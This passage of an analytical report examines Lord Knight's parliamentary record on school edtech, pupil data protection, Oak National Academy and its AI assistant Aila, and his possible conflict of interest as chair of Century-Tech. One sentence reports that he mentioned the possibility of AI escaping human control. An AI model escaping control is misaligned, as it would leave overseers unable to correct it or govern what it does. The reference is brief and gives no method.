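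Knight did not want to shut companies out altogether. He said AI needs plenty of varied data, and if Britain closed off its own, schools would end up using AI developed with data from China, where he thought there were fewer misgivings about privacy. This is a reasonable argument against a ban, but not against Amendment 141, which would have set conditions for using the data and required the ICO to support innovation. He gave no evidence that a shortage of British pupil data would push schools towards Chinese products.

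### From "premature" to a promised code

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, replying for the Labour government, called pupils' data "a live issue" and said ministers were open-minded about a code, but she thought it "premature" to put one in the bill. The ICO was auditing edtech companies, and she wanted its findings to help decide whether a code was necessary and which services it should cover. She added that ministers could already order the ICO to write one. Clement-Jones withdrew his similar amendment and Kidron did not move hers, so there was no vote.

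The government changed its position in January 2025, when the bill returned to the main chamber. It promised to use that existing power to require a code on edtech.

Most of the parliamentary credit belongs to Kidron. She had pressed ministers for certification and better data protection in 2023, led on Amendment 141 and drew on research from a centre she chairs at the London School of Economics. 5Rights' *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children's data in education technology* notes that her foundation and the centre had long called for a code. Knight was one of three peers who signed her amendment. His support as a Labour peer who chaired an AI company may have helped, but there is no evidence it changed ministers' minds.

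The audits later provided much of the evidence Jones had wanted. The ICO's *Edtech examined*, published on 24 June 2026, covers 28 suppliers whose products are widely used in schools. Nearly three-quarters could not prove that their additional uses of children's data were fair, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*. Some used the data to train AI, and one sold anonymised profiles for education research. The ICO also found that 70% failed to document data breaches or handled them incorrectly.

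The 28 companies are about 2% of the 1,200 edtech businesses that the DfE thinks may be active in England, so these percentages may not hold for the rest. The suppliers' trade body stressed the good practice that the ICO had found, and companies accepted 98% of the ICO's 596 recommendations. But the ICO did not name the products, so Jen Persson of Defend Digital Me said schools could not tell which ones had been breaking the law.

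Progress on the code has been slow. In July 2026 the ICO was still discussing with the government the regulations needed to establish it, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. On 3 November Waugh said the government was working on a code of practice for edtech products, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026). The ICO is preparing a separate code on AI that will cover children's data, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

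The DfE has moved faster on certification. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported the idea in October, and the department opened a consultation on 10 November. The department would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if too few companies joined (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). The plans cover AI tutoring tools and the systems that hold pupils' records (Tes, 2026, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*). Companies would have to design products to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm.

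This resembles subsection 6 of Kidron's amendment, but her scheme would have certified compliance with data protection law and the ICO's code, while the DfE's focuses on product safety. Schools still have to work from guidance. The DfE last updated *Data protection in schools* (2023) on 25 November 2026.

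## What does he want government to provide, and does his business role matter?

Knight wants government to advise schools on technology and help them buy it, but not to make products that compete with those already on sale. He has called for a new version of Becta, an agency that closed after the 2010 election, and suggested turning Oak National Academy into it. He chairs Century-Tech, which sells software in the market that such an agency would influence.

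### A successor to Becta

Becta advised schools and ministers on technology from 1998, and negotiated with suppliers so that schools could buy it more cheaply. The coalition government announced Becta's closure in May 2010, within a fortnight of taking office, as part of its spending cuts.

Knight told peers in December 2024 that Becta had been "the authority on what works in technology and education" and that people around the world used its advice. Since Becta's time, he said, school leaders had been "operating kind of blindfolded". He said 25,000 of them were buying technology and very few knew what they were doing "when faced with slick salespeople" (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

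That figure is roughly the number of schools in England, but there are fewer separate buyers because a trust such as E-ACT can buy for all its schools at once. A trust can also employ someone who understands the contracts. The problem is probably worst in small primary schools, where the head may do the buying.

In the same debate, Baroness Kidron gave an example from East Anglia, where a company had persuaded many schools that their paper visitor books broke data protection law, then sold them costly software that stored images of visitors' faces. She also said that almost half of schools' filtering and monitoring services could not recognise harmful content from generative AI. A year earlier she had cited a University College London review of 25 popular maths apps for five-year-olds. Researchers had tested only one for its effect on maths results, and six contained no maths.

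In November 2023, Knight said the new agency would advise schools on the "safety, efficacy and workload implications" of technology and get them the best value when they bought it. For a reading app, that would mean checking whether it exposed children to harmful material, whether they read better after using it, and how much work it saved or added for their teachers. He did not say whether schools would have to follow the advice, whether the agency would run its own trials or what it would cost.

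Some of this work was already happening elsewhere. In her reply, Baroness Barran listed five frameworks for buying school IT. She also mentioned a digital service, on trial in Blackpool and Portsmouth, that helped schools compare their technology with national standards, and £137 million for the Education Endowment Foundation, whose research would include trials of edtech (House of Lords). A new Becta could bring these together, so that a head teacher could find the price, the safety checks and the evidence in one place. It would need to work quickly, though, because AI products change so often that a trial's results may apply to a version no longer on sale.

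Becta was operating when Knight paid for the whiteboards, but teachers still did not get the training he later thought they needed. This is awkward for him because it shows that ministers can spend money badly even when an agency can give them good advice.

### Why he objected to Oak

Oak began in April 2020 as a source of free online lessons during the pandemic. The DfE turned it into a public body in September 2022 and set aside up to £43 million for its first three financial years, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Oak National Academy* (2023).

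On 7 November 2022, Knight attacked the decision, saying the government was "splurging" the money on a service that just over 5% of England's teachers used. He said private equity investors were telling him it put them off British education companies. Parallel Parliament's *Education Technology* (2022) records Barran's reply that it "sticks in my throat" to hear such investors complain about distorted markets after what they had done to children's homes. She added that Oak's website would show more than 80 other curriculum models.

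He made his full case in Grand Committee on 12 January 2023, in a debate opened by Lord Vaizey, a Conservative former culture minister. Five years earlier, Knight had helped to sell Tes Global while the DfE was setting up a competing website for teaching vacancies. He thought the government's site would fail, but it worried investors and, he said, cost the company millions in value. Investors considering a British digital publisher were now asking him similar questions about Oak. On this argument, Oak could damage companies even if few teachers used it.

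Knight also asked why the government needed to intervene when teachers already had plenty of good resources. He could think of three reasons: to make materials easier to find, to improve their quality or value, or to increase central control. He believed the reason was control, and that the DfE wanted to impose "its own narrow view of what a good lesson should look like".

Barran accepted the first two reasons but rejected the third, because schools remained free to choose. She said only 1% of teachers used Oak's resources exclusively, and almost half of its users saved an average of three hours a week. Oak would not publish textbooks, sell anything or produce A-level materials. She expected its effect on the market to be small and thought the public benefit mattered more.

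Lord Liddle, a Labour peer who told the committee he was a close friend of one of Oak's founders, added that Oak would cover every subject, including those that made publishers little money. He had heard that schools with many deprived pupils used it most. These were good answers to the charge that Oak simply duplicated what companies sold, but they did not answer Knight's point about investors.

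Knight was willing to accept a different kind of public body, one that would set standards, get publishers to agree on how their resources could work together, and make sure everyone respected copyright and data protection. It "could even call itself Oak for old time's sake", he said (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Ten months later he called for Oak to become a modern Becta.

Knight distinguishes between writing lessons and judging other people's products. The distinction is real, but an agency that recommends software to every school would also have a lot of influence over teaching. A minister could use the agency's criteria to promote a particular teaching method, and Knight did not explain how he would prevent this.

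### The £2 million for AI

In November 2023 Knight asked why the government was investing £2 million in AI development at Oak "without procurement", when it could have used private companies or at least invited bids. Baroness Twycross, speaking for Labour, asked how much public money was involved and what it would provide. Barran replied that Oak was working with teachers to develop free resources, but did not mention the £2 million or the idea of a new Becta.

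Oak launched Aila, an AI lesson assistant, in September 2024. It helps teachers draft lesson plans and materials, drawing on Oak's existing lessons. The Department for Education's *Oak National Academy Market Impact Assessment* (2025) gives Oak's own figures for its use. Users had opened 30,000 accounts by January 2025, and 18,000 teachers were active in the 90 days to 19 February. Users had created more than 43,000 lessons since the launch. The DfE cautioned that some teachers might only have been trying Aila out, so the figures do not show how many lessons reached a classroom.

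Most suppliers who gave evidence to the DfE feared that Aila would reduce their revenue. One said it had cancelled plans for its own AI tools after Oak's announcement, and another had put similar plans on hold. The DfE removed the companies' names, so it is impossible to tell whether Century-Tech was among them.

ChatGPT may be a more serious competitor to them than Oak. In a January 2024 survey, before Aila existed, 28% of teachers said they had used ChatGPT to support their teaching, compared with 3% for the most popular AI tool made specifically for education.

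### What the reviews of Oak found

The DfE's market assessment partly supports Knight. Officials estimated that British schools, parents and pupils spent about £190–200 million a year on commercial curriculum resources. They concluded that Oak had had a "modest" effect on this market, mainly by making companies more cautious about investing. Several companies had cancelled projects or moved money into products for export.

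Sales in Britain also fell between 2021 and 2023, but officials would not attribute the whole decline to Oak. Teachers' use of Oak barely changed from September 2022 to January 2024. In a DfE survey, 12% of teachers said they had used it to plan lessons in 2023/24. That year, 35% of teachers increased their use of paid resources and 13% reduced it. Use of Oak then rose sharply as it released new lessons, and the DfE expected Oak to affect the market more in future.

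Neither side was neutral, since the suppliers wanted Oak to do less and the DfE was assessing a body it had created. The department's admission about investment is therefore more persuasive than the suppliers' complaints alone. The assessment did not settle Knight's other charge, that Oak was a means of controlling teachers.

Lara Newman, chief executive of the government's school property company, carried out a separate review of Oak between December 2024 and March 2025. Her terms of reference excluded the commercial market. In the Department for Education's *Independent Review of Oak National Academy* (2025), she found that Oak was well run and that the original reasons for creating it still held. Some unions and trust leaders worried that Oak would impose particular teaching methods, but teachers told her team that they always adapted its materials.

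Newman praised Aila for setting a high standard of quality and safety, but she expected the DfE's digital strategy to focus on shaping the market instead of making products, which is close to what Knight wanted. She did not propose a new Becta, and she thought Oak should keep producing lessons and get slightly more money.

Knight's written question about publishing the market assessment is probably the one asked on 21 July 2025, though Parallel Parliament's *Oak National Academy* (2025), which records it, does not name the peer. Baroness Smith of Malvern answered on 28 August that the findings would appear "in due course". Both documents came out on 26 September, according to the Department for Education's *Oak National Academy* (2025). The published assessment omits company names and many of the sales figures, so readers cannot check how far the domestic market fell.

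Ministers kept Oak and increased its budget. They had allocated it £47 million for the three years to 2024/25, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oak National Academy* (2026). For 2026/27 it was due to receive £22.8 million, about 45% more than its yearly average over those three years. Daniel Kebede, the teaching union leader, objected in the National Education Union's *Oak National Academy funding increase* that schools "simply don't rate what Oak provides".

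The British Educational Suppliers Association (BESA), the Publishers Association and the Society of Authors also took the dispute to court. They began a legal challenge in November 2022 and resumed it in September 2025 (BESA, *Statement on Oak National Academy*, 2025). On 24 February 2026 the High Court allowed them to add further grounds (BESA, *Update on Oak National Academy*, 2026).

### Guidance for schools, standards for suppliers

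The DfE published its first statement on generative AI in March 2023, telling schools to keep personal data out of AI tools, protect pupils from harmful content and think about the effect on homework. Later versions allowed more, and by 2025 the department was encouraging teachers to use AI for planning and other tasks as long as they checked the results. Pupils using AI had to be supervised and meet age limits.

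When Knight spoke in December 2024, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch told him that the DfE was developing a framework of safety expectations for suppliers of AI products. It appeared five weeks later and covered filtering, monitoring, security, data protection and testing. In January 2026 the department turned the expectations into standards and added risks such as manipulation, emotional dependence and pupils letting AI do their thinking. The standards set out what a safe product should do, but they were not law. The planned certification scheme would show schools which products met the DfE's requirements.

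Knight did not discuss the generative AI guidance or the product standards in any of his three main speeches on AI. In December 2024 he criticised the DfE over data, saying it did not have "the greatest track record" and had got into trouble with the ICO more than once.

Knight complained that schools lacked advice. Kidron and Lord Russell, who spoke before and after him, complained that schools get guidance when suppliers need rules. A school can lack advice even when it has too much guidance. A head may know from the DfE that software must filter harmful content but not know which of four products does it properly. Knight thought the data code in Amendment 141 would give heads some protection when they bought software, but the code would not tell them whether a product helped children learn.

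### British models and AI regulation

On 21 November 2024 Knight agreed with the Communications and Digital Committee that the government should explore a "sovereign" (British-controlled) large language model, particularly for public services, though he did not mention schools at that point. Earlier in the speech, as recorded on Parallel Parliament, he asked whether Britain had already "missed the boat" on the most advanced language models. He suggested it might do better to adapt existing models, including foreign ones, with British data for health, culture and education.

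A sovereign model would cost more than adapting an existing one, but a foreign company could not withdraw it or change its terms. An adapted model could still suit the English curriculum. If it belonged to an American company, though, schools would still depend on big technology companies, which was Knight's worry.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, called the case for sovereign models "crucial" but did not promise to build one. He repeated the government's promise of a law on the most advanced AI, and said existing regulators would deal with the use of AI in particular sectors (Parallel Parliament). That leaves a gap in schools, where the ICO regulates pupils' data, Ofqual regulates exams and Ofsted carries out inspections, but none of them approves teaching software before schools buy it.

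The promised law had still not appeared when Knight spoke on 5 June 2026. He told the government and Parliament to "have backbone and regulate AI". He said some people might worry about the effect on a US trade deal, but that ministers should put "our society, our cohesion and our children first" (Hansard). He mentioned companion chatbots, addictive design and the possibility of AI escaping human control. He did not say what a law should require or whether it should include rules for schools.

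### Does his role at Century-Tech matter?

Century-Tech and Oak are at least partly competitors. In January 2023 Knight named Century as one of the companies supplying schools with "more personalised AI-powered resources". Century's software gives pupils work, whereas Oak's Aila helps teachers prepare lessons, but both compete for a place in the same classrooms and Oak charges nothing. If the DfE had invited bids for the £2 million of AI work, Century-Tech could have bid.

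In November 2022 Dickens reported in *Lords lobbying minister to scrap Oak paid by ed tech firms* that five peers had signed a BESA-organised letter against Oak. Four had paid roles with potential rivals, and the article implies that Knight was one of them. Will Bickford Smith, who had been an adviser at the DfE while it was setting up Oak, accused the peers of being "in the pockets of edtech companies and publishers".

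Knight replied that peers who worked in the industry understood the damage this "clumsy intervention" would do. He would not reveal his pay, citing confidentiality, but said small companies did not pay their non-executive directors much. Dickens noted that Knight had declared his interests in the Lords. But listeners cannot judge how much he stands to gain without knowing his pay or whether he owns shares.

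His experience is still useful evidence. Few other peers have had to reassure investors about a government competitor, and the DfE later accepted that Oak had affected investment. People without his commercial interests also opposed Oak. Baroness Morris of Yardley, a former Labour education secretary, agreed with "every word" of his January 2023 speech and thought Oak was about control. Baroness Blower, who said she had no interests to declare, argued that the £43 million would come out of a schools budget that was already too low.

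Knight's support for Amendment 141 is evidence that he does not simply argue for whatever suits edtech companies, since the code would have put new duties on suppliers such as Century-Tech. But regulation can also help an established company that can afford to comply when a new rival cannot. Knight also chairs a school trust, so he has reasons to want cheap, safe software for its pupils.

The conflict of interest is most serious in his plan for Oak. Turning it into a new Becta would remove a free competitor to Century-Tech and create an agency whose recommendations could increase the company's sales. Schools might still benefit, because they need independent advice. But if ministers adopted the idea, Knight should have no part in choosing the agency's staff or deciding how it tests AI products while he chairs a company that sells them.
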